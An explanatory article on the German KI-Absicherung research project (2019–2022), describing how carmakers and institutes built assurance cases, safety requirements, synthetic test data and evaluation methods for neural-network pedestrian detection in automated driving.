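# The KI-Absicherung project on the safety of AI perception in automated driving

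## What the project was and the problem it took on

KI-Absicherung (German for "AI assurance") was a research project on the safety of artificial intelligence in self-driving vehicles. From July 2019 to June 2022, German carmakers, suppliers, technology firms and research institutes worked out how to argue, with evidence, that a neural network is safe enough to find pedestrians for an automated car. The network was a deep neural network (DNN), a many-layered model that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as conventional software does. It forms part of the perception function, which turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings.

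Before a carmaker sells a safety-related function, it has to show that the function carries no unreasonable risk. With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do and then check the program against that specification. They can't do this for pedestrian detection, because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. People differ in size, clothing and posture, they push prams, and they step out from behind parked vans. Developers therefore train a neural network on many example images. The trained network is far more accurate than earlier detectors, but safety engineers have no specification to check it against.

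### What the standards required

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, whether the malfunction comes from a random hardware fault or a design mistake. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, rating each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle gets into the situation, and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Engineers assign this level to a safety goal and carry it down, step by step, to individual software requirements, for which the standard recommends development and test methods based on the level. The standard calls for software properties such as freedom from pointer errors and divisions by zero, but sets no failure rate. It also calls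 for methods that secure these properties, such as static analysis, which examines code without running it.

These methods do not detect weaknesses in what a trained network has learned. The code of a DNN consists largely of multiplications and additions, and it can pass every such check even though the network overlooks a child in a dark coat. The hardware works and the program computes exactly what its developers programmed it to compute, so there is no malfunction in the usual sense.

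ISO 21448 covers this second kind of risk under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The risk arises when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. A typical case is a camera system that misses people in fog. Engineers identify as many unsafe scenarios as they can and take measures against them, and they study the driving environment to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of. The standard also requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, part of which engineers can allocate to a subsystem such as perception.

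That fits a trained network much better, yet the standard contains neither the number nor a way to prove that a network meets it. Collecting enough statistical evidence by driving is not feasible. Valeo's final report, *KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), cites an estimate of 240 million test kilometres, which a manufacturer would have to drive and evaluate again after every change to the system. Critical situations are also rare on the road, and no one can repeat a real drive exactly to compare two sensor set-ups. Testing on stored images is cheaper, but a network can react strongly to tiny changes in its input, so good results on the tested images are only limited evidence of how it will perform on others.

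Both standards were also changing while the project ran. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) noted in *Mind the Gaps* that SOTIF at first focused on driver assistance and did not yet address highly automated driving. In *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a talk from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, Hüger (2021) reported that ISO 26262 still had no specifics on machine learning, though experts were discussing them for a third edition. He rated SOTIF as highly relevant to DNN-based perception. The ISO document on AI in road vehicles that became ISO/PAS 8800 was then only a proposal.

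### Assurance cases and Goal Structuring Notation

When no list of approved methods exists, engineers have to make the argument for safety themselves. They do this in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Many engineers call this a safety case, but *Safe AI* (2022) treats "assurance case" as the broader term because the same form of argument can support claims about other properties. The car industry was already familiar with safety cases because ISO 26262 requires them, but it had no agreed way to build one for a neural network.

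A folder full of test reports does not amount to such a case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses the separate work of connecting the documents, so that a reader can see what each contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk. KI-Absicherung did this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a tree. The smallest useful tree has three nodes:

- **Goal:** the pedestrian detector stays accurate enough when noise disturbs the camera image.
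- **Strategy:** test the detector at each strength of noise that the camera can produce in service.
- **Evidence:** a test report with the share of missed pedestrians at each strength.

Nagel describes a slightly larger tree of this kind. Its goal is robustness against two types of disturbance, and its evidence comes from tests on two data sets for each type. Full trees have many layers of sub-goals, and engineers add nodes for context, assumptions and justifications. The notation lets a critic point to the node where the reasoning fails, though it does not make anything safer by itself. A critic might object, for instance, that the artificial noise in the test does not resemble the noise of a real camera.

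Other German projects had already drawn up safety arguments for automated vehicles. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), they did not work out the part about data-driven AI models, which KI-Absicherung took on. Nagel describes the same division of labour with a sister project, V&V Methods, which dealt with the whole chain of functions in the vehicle while KI-Absicherung dealt with individual AI functions inside it.

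### The semantic gap

A GSN tree needs a top goal that someone can check, and such a goal is hard to write for automated driving. Gimm and Schicktanz (2022) give the project's example in *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR): the function must detect every relevant pedestrian early enough for the vehicle to brake or swerve. To test this, an engineer must know whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect a pedestrian, and how much of the pedestrian's body may be hidden. Safety and AI specialists had to discuss even the word "relevant", and Nagel reports that the partners used a two-day workshop in December 2019 to reach a common understanding of it.

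Burton and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the semantic gap, meaning the difference between people's intentions for a system and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. The intentions are implicit and often ambiguous. They include public and legal expectations of a self-driving car, which few people could state as numbers.

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The vehicle's surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe completely. The system itself is also complex and hard to predict. Finally, it makes decisions that used to rest on human judgement, and the most ambitious designs have no driver standing by.

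With machine learning, a network can learn from examples what nobody can specify, but engineers must still show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, and they have no written standard of correctness to check it against. Burton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that assigns a probability of 83% to the presence of a pedestrian in one part of a video frame. In the next frame, which a human could hardly tell from the first, it gives the same object a 26% chance of being a person and a 67% chance of being a road sign.

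One societal benchmark, given in ISO/TR 4804, a technical guideline of the period, is that an automated vehicle should be demonstrably safer than an average human driver. That benchmark applies to the whole vehicle, so an engineer still has to work out how many pedestrians the camera's network can be allowed to miss, given that radar, lidar or a later plausibility check might catch some of them.

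Manufacturers can narrow the gap by confining the vehicle to a mapped district, which makes it less useful, or by adding redundant sensors, which makes it more expensive. Burton and colleagues discuss both options. With either one, manufacturers still have to say how good the network is.

### Partners, money and organisation

The German automotive industry association VDA runs a "flagship initiative" for autonomous and connected driving, in which companies agree on research needs and start large joint projects. KI-Absicherung came out of this initiative. It was the first of the initiative's four AI projects, known as the KI Familie, to start and the first to finish. Volkswagen led the consortium, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) was co-leader and scientific coordinator. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs contributed 19.2 million euros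 of the total budget of 41 million. The ministry's abbreviation changed from BMWi to BMWK during the project, so both appear in the reports.

Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, published for the closing event in June 2022, lists 24 partners:

| Type | Partners |
|---|---|
| Carmakers | Volkswagen, Audi, BMW, Opel |
| Suppliers | Bosch, Continental, Valeo, ZF, Elektronische Fahrwerksysteme |
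| Technology firms | Intel Deutschland, Mackevision, Merantix Momentum, Luxoft, umlaut systems, QualityMinds, Automotive Safety Technologies |
| Research | Fraunhofer IAIS, Fraunhofer IKS, DLR, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, FZI, TU München and the universities of Wuppertal and Heidelberg |

Three external technology firms (BIT Technology Solutions, neurocat and understand.ai) and the project management company EICT bring the total to the 28 partners given in Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*. The membership changed during the project. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020), a press release from the first year, lists 25 partners, including Hella Aglaia, Visteon and Autonomous Intelligent Driving, none of which is on the final list.

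The partners divided the work into five subprojects:

1. "AI function" developed the pedestrian detectors that served as the object of study, in several variants, from simple boxes around a person to an estimate of body posture.
2. "Synthetic data" built the tools for computer-generated street scenes and produced the images for training and testing.
3. "Methods and measures" assembled a toolbox for finding, measuring and reducing the weaknesses of a network.
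4. "Overall assurance strategy" structured the conditions in which the detector has to work, derived safety requirements and built the assurance case.
5. "Project management and dissemination" coordinated the work and kept up contact with standards committees and certification bodies.

The project was structured this way because specialists in AI algorithms, 3D animation and functional safety had until then worked largely apart. Hüger's slides show an "AI Land" and a "Safety Land" that needed a common language. The planned results reflect this need. Of the 147 that Nagel counts, 40 were requirements, catalogues, specifications, definitions and similar items, compared with 18 methods and measures.

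The schedule was tight, and the subprojects ran almost entirely in parallel. First versions of all classes of methods were due by month 18, but a first derivation of safety requirements for the network was due only by month 24. Developers therefore started on their methods before they knew exactly which requirements the methods would have to support. The specialists choosing metrics for the safety argument had the same problem. Nagel reports that in mid-2020 they started from requirements in a research paper by Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, because the project's own requirements existed only in a preliminary version.

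### Why pedestrians at urban junctions

The consortium wanted an example that was narrow enough to study but still mattered in practice. According to Nagel, pedestrians, together with cyclists and motorcyclists, are by far the largest group of people killed in road traffic. The industry has worked on detecting pedestrians since the 1990s, and driver-assistance systems in production cars already warn of them. An automated vehicle depends on detection far more heavily because it has to brake or change course based on what it detects.

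The choice of city junctions made the task harder but also more relevant to carmakers. Gimm and Schicktanz write that rule-based programming no longer suffices in urban scenes because they are so complex, so a carmaker would need a DNN at a junction. The choice also gave the safety argument a definite setting, which is a small part of an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. In the first half of 2020, the partners assessed 19 candidate road layouts and picked two for the next batch of synthetic images.

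### The aim and its limit

*Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's aim as an industry consensus on a method to identify the insufficiencies of AI functions systematically, make them measurable and reduce them. An insufficiency here is a weakness of the trained network, such as poor performance on unfamiliar scenes, that can lead to a dangerous output even when the hardware and software have no faults. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach as risk-based, with an assurance case developed from the evidence.

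The 2020 press release described a stringent chain of argument for the assurance and release of AI modules, but the work plan was more cautious. Work package 4.3, which covered the safety argument, was based on the premise that an AI function is too complex and too dependent on its data for anyone to argue easily that it is safe without additional measures. According to Gimm and Schicktanz, the goal was to develop a procedure for deriving a safety argument and to apply it to an example. The partners expressly did not claim that they could produce a complete safety proof for a specific pedestrian detector.

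According to Nagel, some risk will always remain when a car relies on a technology whose workings people cannot see, but the project wanted to make that risk easier to estimate by turning the "black box" into an ever lighter "grey box".

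## How the safety argument is built

Safety engineers started with an accident and worked down to requirements for the neural network, while machine learning specialists started with the known weaknesses of such networks and looked for remedies. Nagel records that how to connect the two approaches was still an open question in the first half of 2022, the project's last six months.

### From an unsafe control action to a requirement

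For the top-down analysis, the partners used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control and so also covers cases in which no part has broken. Engineers first draw the control structure, a diagram of which component sends commands or information to which. In this project, the pedestrian detector passes its output to the wider perception function, a planner works out whether the paths of the car and the pedestrian will cross, and a controller applies the brake. For each command, engineers then ask when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be dangerous.

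Valeo's part of the analysis centred on one unsafe control action: the car does not brake although a pedestrian is in the zone that is critical at its current speed. The next step is to describe how this could come about. STPA calls each such description a loss scenario, and in the project's version it had four parts. An invented example:

- **Causal factor:** the network is brittle, so small changes in the image can change its output.
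- **Triggering event:** low sun shines into the camera while someone crosses the road.
- **Consequence:** the detector reports nobody, the planner assumes a free road and the car drives on.
- **Requirement:** at every strength of glare that occurs in the ODD, the share of missed pedestrians in the critical zone stays below a stated limit.

The last entry is a machine learning safety requirement, a checkable demand on the network. Engineers derive it from a vehicle-level hazard. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes examples from Gauerhof's research. The vehicle must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, so the detector must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. Other requirements say that the data must include a sufficient range of the environmental conditions in the ODD.

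The safety argument follows the same chain in reverse. If the detector meets all its requirements, none of the loss scenarios can occur, so the perception function receives reliable output and the detector does not cause the car to fail to brake when it should. This holds only if the engineers have found all the loss scenarios. In the second half of 2021, Valeo was still identifying causes of further loss scenarios, which led to new requirements and changes in the control structure.

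The partners also took a long time to write testable requirements. In late 2020 they were working on unambiguous wording and concrete numbers, and in 2021 the method developers sent back comments on individual requirements. Valeo then proposed splitting the requirements into "atomic aspects", each limited to a single safety issue, and the partners assigned metrics to them.

### The catalogue of safety concerns

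The causal factors in the loss scenarios came largely from the machine learning side. In 2020 staff at several partner companies published lists of what can go wrong with a DNN. The one with the most influence on the project's vocabulary came from Bosch. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, define a safety concern as an underlying issue that may make a system less safe, and name nine:

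| Group | Safety concern | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data do not approximate the real world well | Camera angles differ between vehicle variants |
| Data | The world changes over time | New vehicles look different from those in the training data |
| Data | Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown | Test drivers would need an impractical number of hours to meet them by chance |
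| Data | Test and training data are too similar | Consecutive video frames end up in both sets |
| Data | Results depend on the quality of the labels | Wrong labels make test results misleading |
| Network | Its behaviour is incomprehensible | Engineers cannot trace a miss to a cause |
| Network | Its confidence information is unreliable | It can be very confident about images unlike any in training |
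| Network | It is brittle | Noise, weather or a deliberately designed sticker changes the output |
| Metrics | They take too little account of safety | A missed person 500 m away counts as much as one in front of the car |

A concern can leave an insufficiency in the network, which produces an error only when a triggering event occurs. Other concerns, such as incomprehensibility, make it harder for engineers to assess whether the network performs well, even if it does.

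Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a later version of the Bosch catalogue, that collecting errors and fixing them is not enough, because very different conditions can lead to the same error and call for different remedies. A network may overlook a person because of noise in the image or because the training data contained nobody in similar clothes. More training images of such clothes would help only in the second case.

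Two other papers divide the problem differently. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, list poor generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. They include efficiency because a network that needs a lot of computing power leaves less for a redundant second one. They also separate weaknesses inherent in current AI technology, which they accept as given, from those that developers can influence through data, network design and training. Schwalbe and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, which the project funded, list four concerns: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. All three lists include opacity and some form of brittleness, but only Willers and colleagues treat unsuitable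 metrics as a separate concern.

In Valeo's 2022 concept, safety concerns enter the STPA chain as causal factors of loss scenarios, as brittleness does in the invented example above. Meeting the glare requirement also mitigates this part of the brittleness concern, so the same test report provides evidence for both sides of the argument.

### Safety contracts and the 95% criterion

A requirement on the detector makes sense only in light of what the rest of the car does. Engineers record both in a safety contract, which states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The guarantee must specify which pedestrians are relevant, the question the partners discussed at their 2019 workshop. The assumptions cover the neighbouring components. For a detector that draws boxes around people, engineers might assume that they know the quality of the camera signal, and that a later component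 compares the boxes with radar and lidar data and checks whether they are plausible over time. One component's guarantee can then support an assumption about the next component's input.

Valeo also used contracts to divide up the assurance case itself. One team argues that the detector meets a particular requirement and puts its reasoning in a contract. Anyone working higher up the argument tree can rely on the contract's guarantee without knowing the details. At the end of 2020, however, the partners were still discussing what a "guarantee" could mean for a network that will always make some mistakes.

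One answer is a guarantee with a number in it. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, compared ways for image classifiers to estimate their own uncertainty, and the metrics they used take confidence into account. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs on which the network is both correct and confident:

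remaining accuracy rate = correct outputs with confidence above the threshold ÷ all inputs

If the threshold were 70%, a contract for pedestrian detection could require a remaining accuracy rate of 95%, with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios.

Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians enter the critical zone (all numbers in this example are invented). The detector finds 950 of them correctly and with enough confidence, which meets the 95% target. Sensor fusion, which combines camera, radar and lidar data, has to find the other 50. If it misses 2% of people regardless of how clearly they appear in the camera image, the car fails to detect one of the 50. But heavy rain may impair the camera and the lidar at once. If sensor fusion then misses 40% of the 50, the car fails to detect 20 people, even though the detector still meets its target.

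The misses must also be spread equally. If all 50 missed pedestrians were among 100 people the car met at night, the detector would miss every second pedestrian after dark. An equal spread would rule this out, but it would not prove that the detector and sensor fusion fail independently. Engineers have to show that separately by testing the combined system.

### Four kinds of evidence

The project's specialists adapted a causal model from dependability engineering to decide what evidence a contract needs. In this model, the failure is a breach of the contract, and it results from an insufficiency in the network. The insufficiency has causes such as gaps in the training data or a change in the surroundings. Developers can make insufficiencies less likely while they design the network and limit the effects of the remaining ones while the car is driving. The model leads to four kinds of evidence: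 residual failure rates, evaluations of insufficiencies, proof that the controls at design time are effective, and proof that the controls in operation are effective.

Residual failure rates are the most direct evidence. Testers run the detector on labelled images and count the people it misses. The result depends on choices such as how far a predicted box must overlap the true one, and testers have to justify these choices in the test report. Extrapolating from the tested images to all others is a bigger problem because networks are so sensitive to small changes. Willers and colleagues point out that a test result carries over to the road only if the training images, the test images and the scenes on the road are independent samples from the same distribution. Adding rare dangerous scenes by hand conflicts with this condition.

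Evaluating insufficiencies such as brittleness or overconfidence helps engineers judge how far to trust a low failure rate, but they still need to measure the failure rate itself. A detector that handles every tested kind of noise may still miss people in wheelchairs because the training data contained too few of them.

The evidence for design-time controls is about how developers built the network. They might show how thoroughly the training data cover the ODD, or use a visual analysis tool to look for groups of people the network often misses. Often nobody can measure how much such a step improved the detector, so the argument that it helped can only be qualitative.

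Operation-time controls are meant to detect problems while the car is driving. A car can recognise from a map or a rain sensor that it has left its ODD, and a monitor can flag images that differ from the training data. Developers have to prove that the monitor reliably separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Even a good monitor cannot catch the network's mistakes on familiar images, and a warning is useful only if the car can respond safely.

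Schwalbe and colleagues therefore argue for diverse evidence. A low failure rate is stronger evidence of safety if robustness tests found no sudden drop in performance and a monitor covers the conditions that the tests left out, though it is unclear how much stronger.

### Weighing evidence with belief intervals

Valeo examined two mathematical methods for handling uncertainty in arguments about AI, Bayesian belief networks and Dempster-Shafer theory, and judged the latter well suited. Dempster-Shafer theory gives each claim an interval instead of a single probability. The lower end is the degree of belief that the evidence directly supports, and the upper end adds everything the evidence leaves undecided. A wide interval therefore means that the evidence leaves much undecided.

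According to Nagel, the calculation had three steps. First, experts assessed the sub-goals, and their judgements became "masses", which are shares of belief that add up to one. These masses were then used to calculate masses for the top goal. Finally, Valeo used the top goal's masses to judge whether to accept or reject the claim that the detector meets the goal, and how certain that conclusion is.

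The following example illustrates the principle with invented numbers and Dempster's rule, the classic way to combine two bodies of evidence. It does not reproduce Valeo's calculation. In the example, two tests on different data sets both address the claim that a detector is robust against noise.

| | Robust | Not robust | Undecided | Interval for "robust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
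| Test B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Combined | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.77 to 0.91 |

The rule multiplies each mass from test A by each mass from test B. The combinations that favour robustness add up to 0.68 (0.30 + 0.18 + 0.20), those against it add up to 0.08, and 0.12 stays undecided. The remaining 0.12 comes from the combination in which the tests contradict each other. The rule discards this value and divides the other three by 0.88 so that they add up to one.

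The combined interval is narrower than either original, but only because the rule treats the tests as independent. If both data sets came from the same image-generating software, they could share a flaw, and the interval would be narrower than the evidence justifies. The masses also begin as expert opinion, though an engineer who disagrees with the result can see which judgement to dispute. In the project's final months, Valeo applied its method to experimental results for two networks under two types of image disturbance.

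### The change of course in 2021

The partners developed this form of the argument during the project. Work package 4.3 began with three proof strategies, including one to show that the data set was sufficient and one to show that the implementation was correct and performed adequately. In 2020 the team tried the implementation strategy on a single fault, in which pixels outside the box around an object influence how the network classifies it. They traced this fault from the overall safety goal down to one metric, based on heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the network's decision.

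At the start of the second main phase in 2021, the partners concluded that the three strategies were less promising and reorganised the work package. They later left the heat-map argument out of the overall assurance case, even though they had found a place for it. Nagel gives three reasons: the argument was heavily simplified, dealt with a monitor rather than the pedestrian detector itself, and relied on a strategy that the team by then considered outdated.

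From then on the partners wrote smaller pieces of argument, many of them with the evidence workstreams, and fitted them into the whole. Several pieces were safety case patterns, which are GSN trees that engineers can reuse by filling in the details of their own case. The idea dates from late 2020. Arguments about robustness against rain, sensor noise or manipulated images were so similar that Valeo could write one pattern for all of them. An engineer inserts a model of the disturbance, uses it to alter test images, and compares the detector's performance on the altered and unaltered images.

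Another pattern covers whether a data set is representative. It requires a minimum coverage of each relevant feature of the ODD and a suitable balance between common and rare cases. The balance is the more difficult requirement. In 2020 the team asked how to weigh overall performance against rare cases but had no answer at the time.

An argument pattern saves work and lets specialists improve the reasoning in one place, but any mistake in it carries over to every argument that uses it. Valeo revised the robustness pattern after applying it to three types of disturbance. The partners used safety contracts to connect the finished pieces to the overall case. They excluded an argument about a method called Meta LRP because no experiment had yet supported it.

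### Completeness and thresholds

When a safety argument is based on a list of concerns, engineers can deal with every entry and still approve an unsafe detector if the list omits a serious weakness. They have no way to prove that the list is complete. The Bosch catalogue grew from nine concerns to fourteen when Abrecht and colleagues revised it after discussions with other experts. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) have since proposed a method for showing systematically that such concerns are absent, and tried it on a driverless regional train, but showing that known concerns are absent does not reveal unknown ones.

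The project's method reduces this problem because engineers using STPA start by asking why the car failed to stop, which may lead them to a cause that the catalogue lacks. The loss scenarios can also include "performance limiting factors" other than safety concerns. But STPA still depends on what the engineers think of, as Valeo's late additions show. Abrecht and colleagues accept that some unknown risk will remain for any automated vehicle and refer to ISO 21448, which requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their systems on the road.

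The project made less progress on thresholds. From a list of concerns and metrics, engineers can learn what to measure but not which result is good enough. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a network's internal units that the test images activate, and there is no empirical basis for saying what share would be sufficient. The project's requirements have a place for a limit, and the 95% criterion illustrates what one could look like. But to justify that figure, engineers would have to know what residual risk society and the law will accept, which was still unsettled when the project ended.

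A proposal from outside the project would divide the assurance case near the top into two claims. Developers would show, with a stated level of statistical confidence, that the failure rate stays below a limit derived from acceptable risk. They would also show that they had taken every further reasonably practicable safety measure. The second claim cannot replace the first, because a network that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build and still be too dangerous to use.

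### The link to the vehicle

Salay and colleagues object that many assurance cases for neural networks are not properly connected to the safety of the vehicle. They cite a template in which one sample claim is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that the network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not show how the network's accuracy affects the crash rate.

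Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, fills the gap with "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, the detector might miss an object within 20 m in at least 30% of the frames. Engineers set limits on how often the scenario occurs, how often the errors occur and how often a crash follows. As an invented example, if someone steps into the road once every 1,000 km, the detector misses them for too long in one case out of 10,000, and half of these cases end in a crash, then the car has one such crash every 20 million km.

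KI-Absicherung's STPA chain provides the same link in qualitative form. Each requirement on the network traces back to a loss scenario that leads to a car not braking, so an auditor can ask which accident any given test helps to prevent. The chain does not yield a crash rate. According to Nagel, by mid-2021 the project's test results mainly concerned pedestrian detection in two-dimensional images and covered little of the rest of perception and planning. To estimate what the results meant for an emergency braking system, the partners had to assume fictitious algorithms for the missing parts.

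## How the evidence was produced and what it showed

To produce the evidence at the bottom of the argument tree, the partners needed test images labelled with every pedestrian's correct position. They generated these images by computer, built detectors to test on them, and tried methods for finding and reducing the detectors' weaknesses.

### Synthetic street scenes

Real recordings of city traffic are expensive because someone has to mark the pedestrians by hand, and privacy rules in Europe restrict filming in public places. Gimm and Schicktanz explain that with simulated scenes, the labels are easy to obtain and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like, changing one detail at a time. They still consider recordings from real test vehicles indispensable.

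SynPeDS is the project's synthetic data set. The partners produced its images in successive batches, called tranches, and one work package collected and ranked the developers' requests for new scenes. The camera images come with labels and metadata, such as image brightness and the size and position of each pedestrian. An engineer can use the metadata to work out which people a detector misses, as well as how many.

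Valeo added a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, as a plug-in for Intel's ray-tracing software. A real lidar scans the street with a rotating mirror, which distorts the picture and can place some points on the wrong object. Valeo's developers reproduced this distortion. According to Nagel, they then had to supply a second, "ideal" set of points without it as a reliable reference.

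To specify the scenes, the partners wrote an ontology, a structured vocabulary of everything at a junction that could affect the detector. It lists elements such as road users, weather and lighting, and the properties of each that can vary. It also covers physical effects and known connections between factors. If there were ten properties with five possible values each, there would be almost ten million combinations. Engineers can't generate them all, so they have to choose, and they can use the ontology to check what their choice leaves out.

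The synthetic scenes differed from real traffic in several ways, including having fewer pedestrians than real data sets such as KITTI, a widely used collection of street recordings. To measure normal traffic, DLR counted road users at its research junction in Braunschweig, where between 200,000 and 330,000 pass each week. Pedestrians made up 5.2 to 5.8% of them and cyclists 6.1 to 6.5%. DLR also divided the junction into half-metre squares and mapped where people walk, and the consortium considered the results when it specified new tranches.

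At the end of 2020, the project's images also had so little variety in weather and light that Valeo used a different synthetic data set, Synthia, for a test that needed rain and darkness.

Valeo found in real lidar recordings that a scanner on the roof covers a pedestrian's upper body much more densely than the legs, while scanners at bumper height cover the whole body. Most public data sets come from roof-mounted scanners, but carmakers prefer to mount them at the bumper because this needs no extra structure on the roof. A network trained on data from roof-mounted scanners would therefore receive a different pattern of points in a production car.

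In the dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses SynPeDS, Feifel notes large differences in network performance between synthetic and real images, although a human recognises an arm equally well in both. Engineers therefore cannot treat a miss rate measured on synthetic images as an estimate of the miss rate on the road.

### The search for corner cases

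A corner case is a rare and potentially dangerous situation that data sets seldom contain. Earlier researchers had mostly classified corner cases by what a sensor records, from faulty pixels to unusual scenarios. DLR classified them by what happens in traffic, distinguishing rule violations, such as running a red light, from unusual behaviour, such as driving across two lanes.

DLR then picked one entry, the illegal U-turn, and looked for dangerous examples in two weeks of recordings from the Braunschweig junction. The recordings, from June 2019, contain the paths of about 700,000 road users. Gimm and Schicktanz describe the search:

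1. They drew virtual lines across the entry and exit of the junction's western arm, where U-turns are illegal. 408 vehicles crossed both lines.
2. In the same way, they found the pedestrians and cyclists who crossed the road there.
3. Wherever the path of a turning vehicle met the path of a pedestrian or cyclist, they calculated the time between the two passing that point. This gave 8,982 values.
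4. They kept the cases in which the gap was no more than two seconds, which left seven.

This gap, called the post-encroachment time, can be long even in a dangerous encounter if the driver brakes hard and so reaches the point late. DLR therefore also calculated the time to collision, which is the time until the two would collide if neither changed speed or direction. In the most critical case, a pedestrian or cyclist passed 1.44 seconds ahead of the car, and the time to collision fell to 0.69 seconds.

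DLR and the automotive institute ika at RWTH Aachen transferred this scene to the project's simulated junction in Leonberg and created 107 variations. They changed people's positions and postures, the height of the sun, the size of puddles and the density of fog. One variation matches the real conditions as closely as possible.

DLR's method finds behaviour that a scene designer might never think of, but only within a category someone chose in advance. It also worked for U-turns on the southern arm, though this was at the same junction.

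Valeo's engineers instead compared the output of a camera network with that of a lidar network and took disagreement as a sign of a difficult scene. They then looked for what these scenes had in common, such as road type or lighting. If many occurred at high speed, for instance, motion blur might be the cause, and test drivers could record more scenes at that speed. This approach overlooks anyone whom both networks miss.

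### The detectors

The detectors were test objects, so the partners aimed to represent the state of the art rather than set records. Some detectors drew boxes or estimated posture, some used semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "person" or "road", and others added depth data. The partners released new code packages every six months so that everyone could test the same networks.

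Detectors that relied on a single camera had particular trouble judging distance. In the first half of 2020, Valeo tested one that converts a flat box in the image into a three-dimensional box in the street. The engineers supplied perfect flat boxes, so any error had to come from the conversion to three dimensions. The resulting boxes had an average intersection over union (IoU) of only 15.8% with the true ones. IoU is the space that two boxes share divided by the total space that they cover.

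For the project's last code release, Valeo trained a 3D detector on tranches 3 to 5, after removing pedestrians who were hidden from view. It left out tranche 7, which contains DLR's near miss, because using it would have required too many changes to the software. Removing hidden pedestrians makes training easier, but a person stepping out from behind a parked van is partly hidden at first, when early detection matters most.

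### The mechanisms

The partners assembled roughly 80 mechanisms, the project's word for methods that measure or reduce an insufficiency. Nagel compares them to a doctor observing a patient from outside, taking measurements inside the body or operating. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2022) survey such methods in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a book chapter with 41 authors, many of them from the project.

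AugMix, which Volkswagen contributed, changes the network itself. During training, the software applies several random series of alterations, such as rotations or colour changes, to an image and blends the results with the original. Training penalises the network if its outputs for the original and the altered versions differ. Developers hope that the network will learn to ignore superficial changes.

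Developers use heat maps to look inside a network. Such a map can reveal, for example, that a detector relied on the zebra crossing and not on the person. The company umlaut worked on producing heat maps fast enough to spot anomalies while the car is driving, and on a measure, based on heat maps, for checking a network before it goes into service.

Testing a detector from the outside requires only the images and the detector's output. With neurocat's corruption framework, for example, a tester can blur part of an image and check whether the detector still finds the people in it.

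Other mechanisms monitor the network in operation. Bosch contributed a variational autoencoder, a second network that compresses each camera image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train it on the same images as the detector. They expect it to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error could indicate that the detector's output is unreliable.

### The evidence workstreams

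At first, the partners discussed these mechanisms one at a time in "evidence workshops". In 2021 they moved to evidence workstreams, each of which examined several mechanisms that address the same safety concern. A workstream has four roles:

- The method developer builds the mechanism, states what data it needs and defines how to measure its effect.
- The data engineer creates and manages the data and analyses how well they cover the possible situations.
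- The test engineer writes the test specification.
- The safety engineer checks that the results are valid and turns them into evidence for the assurance case.

Method developers and safety engineers first rank the available mechanisms for a given insufficiency and choose some of them. The test engineer then designs an effectiveness test, and the data engineer checks whether there are enough data for a statistically significant result. The method developer implements the mechanism and runs the test only after these steps. This order makes it harder to pick a test that happens to suit the mechanism. But developers test their own work, so much depends on how critically the safety engineer examines the result.

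If the mechanism is effective enough, it becomes part of the system and the safety engineer uses the test report as evidence. If not, the team can improve it or combine it with another mechanism and retest, or choose a different one from the catalogue. If a weakness still remains, engineers may have to revise the safety requirements or add another component to the vehicle.

In practice, it was difficult to show that a mechanism's effect was statistically significant. Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so a mechanism may appear to help only because of a lucky training run. To rule this out, developers would have to train each network several times, which takes a lot of time and computing power.

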